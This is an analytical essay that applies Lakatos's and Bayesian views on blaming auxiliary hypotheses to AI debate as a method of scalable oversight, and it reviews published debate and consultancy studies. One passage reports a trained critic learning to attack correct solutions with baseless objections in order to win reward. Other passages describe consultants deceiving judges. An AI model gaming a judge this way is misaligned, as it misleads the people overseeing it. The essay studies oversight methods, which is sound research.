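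The third question also requires a researcher who blames a weak judge for one failure to apply the same standard to the successes, some of which involved very weak judges, such as the digit classifier. Meehl warned against "gerrymandering" auxiliaries, by which he meant adding a factor to explain the one group where a theory failed without asking what that factor implies for the groups where it succeeded.

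The table puts these questions to three explanations of disappointing results from earlier sections.

| Explanation | Doubted beforehand? | Separately testable? | Predicts where the protocol works? | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's objections were too long (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) | After preliminary runs, before the main ones | Yes, by limiting their length | Yes: debate should help once the limit is in place | Yes, with a modest gain |
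| The critic was no better than the judge, or the judge did not check its claims (Elasky and colleagues) | Partly: the five pairings that suggested it include the two failures | Yes, by measuring each model's accuracy and the judge's checking | Yes: only where the critic is better and the judge checks | Not by those five pairings |
| Participants had too little time, motivation and access to sources (Recchia and colleagues, first experiment) | They listed these reasons when explaining the result | Yes, by changing each one | Yes: a benefit should appear once all three improve | No, though the protocol changed too |

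The excuse about long objections had the most success and is the closest in the table to the Neptune case, although finding a planet within a degree of its predicted position is far more impressive than finding a gain of about two points. The excuse about time, motivation and sources resembles the Vulcan case, though its test was less conclusive because the protocol changed. The explanation from Elasky and colleagues is still untested, as the prediction of Neptune was before Galle looked for the planet. New pairings of models would test it, especially if the team wrote down beforehand which pairings should show a benefit.

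Lakatos thought that even a long list of failed excuses does not refute a programme. In his view, a test involves at least two rival theories as well as an experiment, and scientists should regard a theory as falsified only when they have a better one. To count as better, the new theory has to explain what the old one got right and predict new facts, some of which have been confirmed.

The suggestion that Bowman and colleagues' participants simply deferred to the model when unsure comes close to meeting these conditions, since its prediction about very hard questions was correct. It has narrowed the range of tasks on which there is good evidence for the claim that people can use a model's help to check its answers. But it does not explain the gain on long stories, so it has not replaced that claim.

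### What is the hard core of debate?

Debate researchers have never published a list of the claims they refuse to give up, so one has to infer the hard core from how they respond to failures. The optimal-play theorem needs no protection from experiments. The judging claim is not part of the core either, because Irving and colleagues expected it to hold in some settings and fail in others. A researcher can therefore give it up for tired judges or for questions about taste and keep working on debate.

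A more general claim seems to survive every failure, namely that under some set of rules, training AI systems to win arguments before a weaker judge makes them give honest answers. The claim is only that such rules exist, and a claim that something exists is very hard to refute when it doesn't specify where. Lakatos gives the example "There exists a substance which can turn all metals into gold", which no list of failed substances could disprove. A list of failed protocols can't disprove the core of debate for the same reason. Lakatos allows a hard core to be irrefutable in this way, but the programme's testable predictions then have to come from the belt, which consists of claims about particular rules, judges and tasks.

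A team that trained language models on debate games in 2026 offered a loose way to divide this belt. They distinguished the "initialisation", mainly the debaters' prompts and starting weights, from the "core evolution operator", which covers the order of turns, what each participant sees and how the judge assigns rewards. They suspect that the effects of the initialisation may fade as training continues, whereas the rules determine where training can lead. The team expects to keep revising the core evolution operator, so despite its name it is not a hard core in Lakatos's sense.

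This distinction makes some excuses easier to test. If badly worded prompts caused a failure, it should fade as training goes on. If the rules caused it, it should persist through longer training and appear with other models too. When their critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, baseless objections, the team blamed the rules, because the critic had the last word and gained only when the judge rejected a solution. They therefore expected much the same behaviour from different models and on different tasks.

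They also suggested two repairs: penalising the critic when the other debater could show that an objection was spurious, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They did not know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or leave researchers playing "whack-a-mole" as subtler failures appeared.

Lakatos too worried that a series of patches can predict new facts, and even have some of them confirmed, without adding up to a research programme. He thought much of the social psychology of his day was like this. His example from physics is the last phase of Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom. When its formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, Bohr's followers replaced the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1). The new formula fitted the data, but nothing in the theory had led them to it.

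A research programme should give its members some idea of which problem to expect next. Debate sometimes does this. In 2018, before anyone had trained a language model on debates, Irving and colleagues described how debaters might forget to expose lies once both had become honest. A careful reader of the rules could also have predicted the advantage of speaking last. By contrast, the 150-word limit on a critic's objections does not follow from the theory of debate. It worked, but it resembles the repair to Bohr's formula unless someone can derive a suitable length from what is known about the judge.

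Some findings could threaten the core. The 2026 team mentions colleagues' forthcoming work suggesting that a critic with fixed weights may do better than one trained alongside its opponent. If that result holds up widely, researchers could still use critics and might still call the method debate, but they would have given up the idea that competition during training keeps both sides honest. Lakatos would call that a new programme rather than a repair to the old one.

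### What counts as a new fact

This view depends on what counts as a new fact. Lakatos excluded more of the same. If someone already knows that swan A is white, the theory that all swans are white gains little when swan B turns out to be white too. Success for debate on a second reading test in which debaters quote from a story the judge cannot see would be close to more of the same. The benefits that Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 on programming, logic and mathematics are better candidates for new facts, because there was reason to expect debate to fail on such tasks. In 2024, it had shown little or no advantage over a judge working alone when everyone saw the same material.

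Lakatos at first also excluded facts that scientists already knew. This ruled out Mercury's motion, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein explained it, even though almost everyone thought the explanation counted in his favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar amended the rule. On Zahar's version, a known fact can count as new if no rival theory predicts it and the scientist did not design the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had developed general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury's motion counted as new.

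John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes held that the support a fact gives to a theory depends only on the fact and the theory, not on which came first. *The paradox of predictivism* introduces the puzzle of whether timing matters with an example of two financial advisers. Both can explain how investments have moved over the past five years, but only one gave the explanation beforehand. Most people would probably trust that adviser more, plausibly because the other could have adjusted the explanation until it fitted.

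Machine-learning researchers have many chances to make such adjustments. A team can try dozens of prompts and rules on one benchmark and publish the combination that works. Success on that benchmark is then very little evidence for the protocol, even if the benchmark was new to everyone else. On Zahar's version, an old benchmark can still be a real test if nobody used it to design the protocol. This helps oversight research, which has few good datasets, but readers need to know what the team tried before the final experiment.

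### How long a programme deserves shelter

Lakatos thought that new programmes need time. Their first versions may describe only idealised cases, as Newton's model of a single planet did, and he called subjecting them to strict tests "dangerous methodological cruelty". He wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from an established rival for a while, provided that the young programme would count as progressive if the rival did not exist.

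Two of his cases resemble excuses that debate researchers might offer. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Chlorine, with a measured weight of about 35.5, appeared to refute him. His supporters blamed impure samples, and chemists spent much of the century purifying chlorine without changing the result. In the twentieth century, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, an impurity that ordinary chemical purification does not remove and that nobody in 1815 could have described.

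The other case concerns the choice of task. Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, conflicted with the available measurements when he proposed it in 1933–34. Most of the research then concentrated on one substance, radium E. Lakatos cites two physicists who wrote in 1966 that this had been an "unfair test", because radium E turned out to be a very special case. The claim that the first debate benchmarks were unrepresentative is the same kind of argument.

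These stories show that such excuses can be right, but not how often. Historians remember Prout and Fermi because physicists eventually vindicated them, at least in part. Many other scientists must have wrongly blamed impure samples or unsuitable materials, but few people tell their stories. Lakatos admitted that his standards rely on hindsight. In his view, an experiment becomes "crucial" only after a programme has lost and failed to recover, so his standards help a historian more than they help someone who has just obtained a null result.

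The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, this standard forbids nothing. If a programme may recover after ten bad years, its supporters can always ask for an eleventh. But adding a limit creates a different problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If funding agencies stopped supporting every degenerating programme, they would end some that were about to recover, and Lakatos had criticised Popper for this kind of mistake. If nobody acts on the standard, people can use it to call a programme degenerating but not to stop it.

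Lakatos replied that his standard was for appraising programmes, not for telling scientists what to do. In his view, they may keep working on a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures publicly. The encyclopedia reports no developed answer to Feyerabend's dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters to him and describes the problem as still open.

Requiring a public record is useful even without a deadline. If a team publishes each excuse, the prediction that follows from it and the result of the test, it cannot quietly move on to the next excuse, and readers can count how many have failed. Oversight researchers would need to publish their preliminary runs and abandoned protocols along with the final protocol.

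Lakatos's tolerance also extends only to continuing the research, since by rejecting a programme he meant ceasing to work on it. A company deciding whether to supervise a powerful model with debate needs to know how well the present version works. The possibility that debate might recover in twenty years, as Prout's idea did after a hundred, is no reason to rely on it now. A funder has a harder decision, because it must choose how much money to give a programme with a mixed record, and "progressive" and "degenerating" do not translate into amounts.

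## The view that blame should be divided by probability

Bayesians treat confidence in a hypothesis as a probability between 0 and 1, and use Bayes's theorem to work out how far evidence should change it. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. On this view, a failed prediction can lower the probability of both the core idea and its auxiliary hypotheses, usually by different amounts, so researchers need not choose only one to blame. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach wrote in 1989 that Bayes's theorem answers the questions Lakatos had left open. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, quotes this claim to dispute it, and notes that Howson and Urbach rely on a strategy the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979.

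### Why Newton's theory lost almost nothing

Dorling's example was the moon, which astronomers had found to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived this from Newton's theory, and astronomers took the agreement as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the same data then counted against Newton's theory. Yet astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to affect the moon's apparent motion.

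Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this reaction was rational given what astronomers believed. He guesses that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. The mismatch should then have lowered the theory's probability to 0.897 and the auxiliary's to 0.003.

Newton's theory survived because the alternatives did no better, not because it started out more probable. When Dorling reversed the starting probabilities, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, the theory fell only to 0.56 while the auxiliary fell to 0.07. By Dorling's estimate, only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to ones that would make the moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Unlike giving up the auxiliary, giving up Newton's theory would not have explained the data.

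Dorling thinks the social sciences are usually different. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. Rival theories had predicted the rise, so the failure was bound to damage Marx's theory.

A debate experiment is closer to Marx's case than to Newton's. The obvious rival to "debate helps a weak judge" is "debate does not help", which predicts a null result. Defenders of debate should therefore expect a null result to lower the probability of their hypothesis more than the trouble with the moon lowered the probability of Newton's theory.

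### The blame for one null result

The following example applies Dorling's method to an invented study with invented numbers. Dorling himself did not write about AI oversight. H is the core idea that debate helps a weak judge reach the truth. A is the claim that every auxiliary hypothesis holds. N is a null result, and P(N | H) is the probability of N given that H is true.

Bayes's theorem gives the new probability of H:

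P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / P(N)

A null result can occur under H in two ways, because the auxiliaries may hold or fail. If H and A are independent before the experiment, meaning that learning about one would not change the probability of the other, then:

P(N | H) = P(N | H and A) × P(A) + P(N | H and not-A) × P(not-A)

The overall probability of a null result adds in the chance of getting one when H is false:

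P(N) = P(N | H) × P(H) + P(N | not-H) × P(not-H)

Suppose the team starts with P(H) = 0.6 and P(A) = 0.3, and accepts these illustrative chances of a null result:

| | Auxiliaries hold | An auxiliary fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate helps | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Debate does not help | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The 0.1 allows for bad luck in a sound study, and the 0.95 leaves a 5% chance of a spurious gain.

- P(N | H) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66
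- P(N) = 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.776
- P(H | N) = 0.396 / 0.776 = 0.51

For the auxiliaries, P(N | A) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.44, so P(A | N) = 0.44 × 0.3 / 0.776 = 0.17. One null result has lowered the probability of the core idea from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of the auxiliaries from 0.30 to 0.17.

A prior of 0.3 for the auxiliaries is compatible with a careful experiment, because A is a conjunction. If a study relies on eight independent assumptions and each is 86% likely to hold, the chance that all eight hold is about 0.3.

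Now suppose the team had checked its auxiliaries first. It measured how many flaws the debaters could find, confirmed that the judge followed the arguments, and cleaned the answer key, until P(A) reached 0.9. With eight assumptions, each would have to be nearly 99% likely. P(N | H) is now 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and P(N) is 0.488. The same null result lowers the probability of H from 0.60 to 0.22, and that of A only from 0.90 to 0.81. Most of the blame now falls on the core idea, solely because the team knew more about its set-up beforehand.

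Astronomers have done this kind of checking since Galileo. The philosopher Elliott Sober recalls in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) that Galileo tested his telescope on ships' flags and inscriptions on distant buildings, which he could verify by other means, before he relied on it to observe Jupiter.

Unchecked studies are more informative when they succeed than when they fail. With P(A) = 0.3, a significant gain would raise P(H) from 0.60 to 0.91. It would also raise P(A) to 0.75, since the gain is evidence that the set-up worked. This result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a spurious gain. If debate had a 30% chance of raising accuracy for some unrelated reason, such as showing the judge more of a hidden text, a significant gain would raise P(H) only to 0.63.

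### A run of null results

Suppose that five studies with the original, unchecked auxiliaries all produce null results. How much the probability of H should fall depends on whether one false auxiliary could explain all five. In the middle column below, each study relies on its own auxiliary, which has a 0.3 chance of holding regardless of the other studies. In the right-hand column, all the studies rely on one shared auxiliary, such as that current models are strong enough to debate well. The chances of a null result are the same as before.

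| Null results so far | P(H), a separate auxiliary each time | P(H), one shared auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

With separate auxiliaries, the five probabilities multiply. P(N | H) is 0.66 each time, and P(N | not H) is 0.95. The odds on H (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) therefore fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.66 / 0.95)⁵, or about 0.24, which is a probability of about 0.20.

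If all five results depend on the same auxiliary, the chance of five nulls under H is 0.3 × 0.1⁵ + 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If H is false, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The odds on H therefore fall only to 0.80, and its probability to 0.44.

The gap between the columns comes from the number of things that must have gone wrong. If debate works, there was a 70% chance that the one shared fault was present, but only a 17% chance that all five separate faults were. The excuses in the middle column are hard to believe together, even though each is as plausible on its own as the one on the right.

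Five null results are always more probable with one shared auxiliary than with five separate ones that are equally likely to fail, as long as the auxiliary is uncertain and affects the chance of a null result under H. The particular numbers change only the size of the gap. Real excuses often fall between the two columns. For example, "the models were too weak" and "the prompts were poor" are different excuses, but stronger models may cope with poor prompts.

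Lakatos's series of excuses for the straying planet belongs in the middle column, and so does defending debate by blaming something different after every failure.

The possibility of a shared fault limits how much failed experiments lower P(H), but only while that fault could still be present. If a sixth team used much stronger models, checked its set-up until P(A) was 0.9, and still found nothing, P(H) would fall from 0.44 to 0.13.

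The right-hand column is easy to get wrong because H and A are no longer independent after the first null result. If debate does help, the set-up almost certainly failed. The chance that the auxiliaries hold is now about 0.05 if H is true and still 0.30 if it is false. Putting 0.51 and 0.17 back into the formula as independent priors gives 0.46 after the second null result, but the correct figure is 0.49.

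### A null result against a positive one

Debate has succeeded in some experiments and failed in others, and Dorling works through a case in physics where two experiments also disagreed. Quantum theory predicted certain correlations between particles that the rival local hidden-variable theories ruled out. Richard Holt looked for the correlations and did not find them, but John Clauser found them using somewhat different apparatus. Clauser examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it and got Holt's result when he used it.

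Dorling supposes that both men gave quantum theory a probability of 0.45 and were 0.8 confident that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough. Holt's null result then lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14. Holt expected this result, but it also lowers confidence in his apparatus to 0.69, because insensitive apparatus would have produced the same result. Dorling suggests that this is why Holt did not publish.

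Confidence in Clauser's apparatus starts lower, at 0.5. Even so, a preliminary positive result with a 1% chance of being a fluke raises the probability of quantum theory from 0.14 to 0.89 and lowers confidence in Holt's apparatus to about 0.07. The shift is this large because many faults can hide a real effect, but in this example only chance could have produced a false positive.

One clear success for debate could outweigh several null results in the same way, but Clauser's result had that effect mainly because his correlations had only a 1% chance of appearing for some other reason. If that chance had been 20%, his result would have raised the probability of quantum theory only to 0.33. Positive results in oversight research often have other explanations, including extra evidence and easy baselines.

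### How complete is the excuse?

In the example, a null result had a 90% chance if debate helps but an auxiliary fails. This treats nearly every fault as serious enough to wipe out the benefit. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, calls a stricter version of this the consistency assumption, under which the only alternative auxiliaries considered are ones that would make the observed data practically certain.

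Gershman, a psychologist, uses the assumption to explain why people keep beliefs that the evidence seems to contradict. He argues that someone who is confident in a central belief, and who readily thinks of auxiliary hypotheses that fit the anomaly, can keep the belief while following the rules of probability exactly. Others often attribute this persistence to motivated reasoning. He also thinks that people tend to expect a few powerful causes and to distrust chance. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something else was blocking it.

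Experimenters can make the same move when a null result was just bad luck. They can also overestimate how much a real fault explains. Debaters who find only half the flaws in a false answer should still help the judge a little, and a good study would sometimes detect that help. If the chance of a null result when H is true and an auxiliary has failed is 0.5 instead of 0.9, one null result lowers the probability of H from 0.60 to 0.38, well below the earlier 0.51. Weak debaters are therefore a much poorer excuse for a null result than debaters too weak to have helped at all.

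In Gershman's view, calling an auxiliary hypothesis ad hoc adds nothing to the probability calculation. The label applies to hypotheses that were improbable beforehand but would make the data very probable if true, and the calculation already includes both probabilities.

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula in 2001 that leaves out most of these inputs. It assumes that the result affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true:

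P(H | N) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

With the unchecked auxiliaries this gives 0.51, as before. With the checked ones it gives 0.13 instead of 0.22, because it assumes a sound study never produces a null result by chance.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. An experiment rarely shows only that a conjunction is false. Suppose that the judges in a failed debate study did not improve, and the transcripts also show that they repeatedly sided with the more fluent debater over the correct one. That pattern is evidence against debate beyond the null result. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate only the part of the evidence's effect that comes from the conjunction being false. On this reading, the formula can handle the main result of an oversight study, but the further evidence in the transcripts needs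 a separate calculation.

### Comparing hypotheses without priors

Sober thinks much of this can be done without priors. He uses likelihoods, the probabilities of the result under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary. In his example, a patient tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two test kits was used. One kit gives a positive result for 99.7% of people with the disease and 0.2% of people without it, and the other for 99% and 0.5%. The positive result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 with the first kit and by 198 to 1 with the second, so it is strong evidence of disease whichever kit was used. It is almost no evidence about which kit that was. Sober concludes that evidence can bear on a hypothesis and an auxiliary very differently, contrary to the view often drawn from Duhem and Quine that it must count for or against both together.

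The table of chances for the imaginary debate study permits the same comparison. If the auxiliaries hold, a null result favours "debate does not help" over "debate helps" by 0.95 to 0.1, or 9.5 to 1. If an auxiliary fails, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.9, which is almost even. With these figures, blaming an auxiliary can at most make a null result nearly irrelevant to whether debate helps, and cannot turn it into evidence for debate.

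Likelihoods also show when more of the same data will not help. A null result has a probability of 0.9 if debate helps but the set-up failed, and 0.95 if debate does not help and the set-up was sound, so repeating the study with the same set-up would hardly separate these two packages. Sober accepts that evidence sometimes cannot discriminate between such packages, though he thinks these cases are rare in science. They may be common in oversight research, because few teams have checked their auxiliaries separately. Separating the packages requires a different experiment, such as one that tests the debaters alone.

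Without priors, likelihoods cannot tell anyone how confident to be in debate. They are also hard to assign when a hypothesis is vague. "Debate helps" covers both a one-point gain and a twenty-point gain, but with 400 questions, the first would nearly always produce a null result and the second almost never would. A single figure for P(N | H and A) has to average over all the possible gains, and Sober sees no objective way to weight them in cases like this. He turns instead to model selection criteria such as the Akaike information criterion, which uses a hypothesis's fit to existing data and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how accurately it will predict new data. A debate study could avoid the difficulty more simply by comparing definite hypotheses, such as a ten-point gain and no gain, though supporters of debate would then have to specify the size of the gain.

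### Where do the numbers come from?

Mayo calls the Bayesian solution "Dorling's homework problem". The student is given an episode from the history of science and has to find probabilities that make the scientists' reaction rational. But swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary would justify the opposite reaction just as well, so she thinks the exercise does not show which hypothesis deserves the blame. Sober similarly objects that a calculation from one person's subjective priors gives nobody else a reason to share the conclusion.

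Part of this objection can be answered, because one null result in the example multiplies the odds on H by 0.66 / 0.95, or about 0.69, whatever the prior for H was. An enthusiast who started at 0.9 should move to 0.86, and a sceptic who started at 0.3 should move to 0.23. They still disagree about debate, but they can agree on how much the study counted against it if they agree about the auxiliaries, which researchers can investigate.

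The answer does not work for the auxiliaries themselves. After the same null result, the enthusiast's confidence that the set-up was sound drops from 0.30 to 0.08, while the sceptic's drops only to 0.24. The enthusiast is now almost sure that the experiment was flawed, even though nobody has re-examined it, purely because of a prior belief in debate. Mayo's rule forbids this, because it requires an excuse to pass a test of its own, and confidence in the main hypothesis is not such a test. Her rule seems better for a published diagnosis, but the Bayesian figure is still useful for choosing which auxiliary to test next.

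Dorling insisted that conclusions should hold under reasonable changes to the inputs, and his result about the moon holds over a wide range of them. The conclusion from a single null result for debate doesn't meet this standard, because the probability of H ends at 0.51 if P(A) is 0.3 and at 0.22 if P(A) is 0.9. Someone who has not examined the set-up should therefore be unsure how much one null result means.

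This sensitivity invites motivated choices. With the other inputs unchanged, a defender who wants H to stay at 0.5 or above after one null result needs P(A) to be no more than a third. That is easy to assert after the result, when anyone can find reasons to think the set-up was poor. It is much harder to assert beforehand, because it means telling a funder that the study has little more than one chance in three of detecting a benefit even if debate works. Gershman is right that holding on to a belief need not be motivated reasoning, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not it is. The main safeguard is writing down the prior before the experiment, which could also help a team decide when to stop blaming the set-up.

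The assumption that H and A are independent is another weak point. Keep P(A) at 0.3 overall, but suppose that the auxiliaries have a 0.5 probability of holding if debate works. One null result then lowers the probability of H to 0.44. If they instead have a 0.1 probability of holding when debate works, the probability of H falls only to 0.56. Dorling thinks that defining the auxiliary carefully can usually restore independence. He discusses Freud, who explained away a contrary report from a patient's parents by saying that they had repressed the memory. To assess that excuse, one has to describe the conditions for repression without relying on Freud's theory. Similarly, "the debaters were good enough for debate to work" builds H into A, a defect that can be avoided by saying instead that "the debaters found at least 80% of the planted errors".

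Another problem is that "not-H" is a catch-all for every way H could be false, including ways nobody has thought of. Mayo points out that Dorling's prior of 0.9 for Newton leaves only 0.1 for all of them. The 0.95 in the debate example depends on the assumption that if debate does not help, nothing else about it will raise accuracy. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesianism in general but admits that it handles new theories badly. When scientists propose a theory that no one expected, it has no prior, and saying that it was somewhere in the catch-all does not help much. If someone explained why debate helps with some kinds of question and hurts with others, researchers would have to recalculate the probabilities.

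### Agreement and disagreement with Lakatos

Howson and Urbach were students of Lakatos, as Hartmann notes, but Lakatos was not a Bayesian. He wrote that the attempt to base a theory of knowledge on probability "has been degenerating for a long time". Hartmann doubts that Dorling's treatment of the moon would have changed Lakatos's mind.

The two accounts still agree that scientists can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction, and that what its rivals can explain matters as much as the failure. Both can also treat a partial failure as a success. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether tiny circulating currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could say why. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the currents, because without them there was no reason to expect an effect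 close to that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

The Bayesian view and Lakatos's differ over the hard core, which Lakatos let scientists choose to shield from refutation. Gershman points out that the probability calculus does not distinguish in principle between central and auxiliary hypotheses. Central claims are better protected only when they have more evidence behind them, and in the example H loses some probability with every null result, even when there is a good alternative explanation for it. A Bayesian can thus become nearly certain that debate does not work before anyone has found a better method of oversight, whereas Lakatos would not call a programme falsified until a better rival had appeared.

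Bayesians also don't require an excuse to predict new facts. If independent tests have already shown that the debaters could not find errors, "the debaters were too weak" is a good explanation of a null result even if it predicts nothing further, though Lakatos would have called it ad hoc. A bold new prediction doesn't make an excuse more probable until someone confirms it, and the size of the increase then depends on how improbable the new fact was otherwise. The Bayesian rule seems right about how much to believe an excuse. Lakatos's rule has an advantage when the priors are in dispute, as they are for debate, because people who disagree about how likely an excuse was can still agree on whether its prediction came true.

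## Did the early debate studies fail because of the debaters or the task?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published five debate studies that built on one another. Two found no benefit, two found a clear one, and one found a benefit on some tasks but little or none on others. All five used questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The two main possible explanations for the failures are that the debaters argued too poorly, or that the task was unsuitable because debate helps mainly when the debaters have evidence that the judge cannot see.

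### Two null results with human writers

The first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used human writers in place of AI debaters. The writers were 14 experienced freelancers who read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for answers to questions about them. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

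The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, they were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the excerpts added, and 72% with both the excerpts and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so the excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

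Parrish and colleagues suggested several reasons for the failure. The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. Debate might need another turn for each side to attack the other's case. The time limit was also artificial, although varying it between 60 and 120 seconds in pilot runs had made almost no difference. Finally, some judges distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

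Later that year, the team tested whether debate needs another turn. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the original arguments and paid writers to attack them. They also used a trial to select the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain.

Judges answered twice, and were right 73% of the time after the opening arguments and 72% after the counter-arguments. With the excerpts but no arguments, they were right 75% of the time at both points. The team then changed the payments so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, and the arguments still made no significant difference.

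This null result is more informative than the earlier one because the team had changed so much. If the short time limit, careless judges or missing rebuttals had been the only obstacle, removing it should have produced a benefit. But there may have been several obstacles, or the team may not have removed the real one.

To check the quality of the arguments, two members of the research team separately scored each argument for four stories from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing one. The average scores were between 7.1 and 7.9, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. Scores from team members are not fully independent, but they make it harder to blame incompetent writing. People wrote all the arguments, so the limitations of 2022 language models cannot explain either result.

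### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues got the first clear success in 2023, when judges reached 84% accuracy in debates between people and 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues list three ways in which their experiment differed from the 2022 ones:

- The judges never saw the story, apart from short quotations that the software certified as genuine.
- A debate could continue until the judge chose to stop it, so debaters always had to expect another rebuttal.
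- The judge could ask the debaters questions.

The 2023 study differed from the 2022 one in other ways too. Its 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They practised for months and learned the right answer after every debate. The researchers selected questions that required more context from the story. The baseline in 2022 was to show judges the excerpts chosen by both sides without the arguments, whereas in 2023 it was consultancy.

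In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) explained that the team used human debaters because language models had only just begun to manage the task. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the humans did. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans.

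These data do not clearly show that GPT-4 did worse than the human debaters, because the sample was small. With 87 GPT-4 debates and 76 consultancies, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of debate runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 10, and the gain with human debaters was also 10 points. A clear difference would have been good evidence that debater skill matters, because the rules and the hidden story stayed the same.

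Changing the debaters also changed the consultancy baseline. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A weak model can therefore make debate look useless both by arguing badly in debates and by making consultancy safer than it would be with a skilled deceiver.

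### Models that argue more persuasively

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) kept the hidden story and the consultancy baseline but used AI debaters throughout. The main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 arguments for every turn, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. Consultants had 300 words per round, so the judge read about the same amount in both conditions.

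When the judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, it was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time. They did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they could question the debaters and when they only read a finished transcript.

The team then held a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, built from four models with different amounts of optimisation. They gave each one an Elo rating, the measure chess players use to infer skill from wins and losses. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

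Khan and colleagues first tried debate without hidden text, and it mostly failed. When GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten existing benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve a weaker judge, Claude 2, on exam questions. The team then recommended QuALITY to other researchers, partly because a judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters. In their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, they limited their conclusion more carefully than in the paper's title, calling debate suitable in "the QuALITY hidden-information setting".

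### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended to other settings. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same text. The remaining task included images, which the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

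When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than alone. All four judges did better reading the article directly than relying on debate.

When everyone saw the same text, the results depended more on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues give little weight to the last two results, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. On the task with images, debate made no significant difference.

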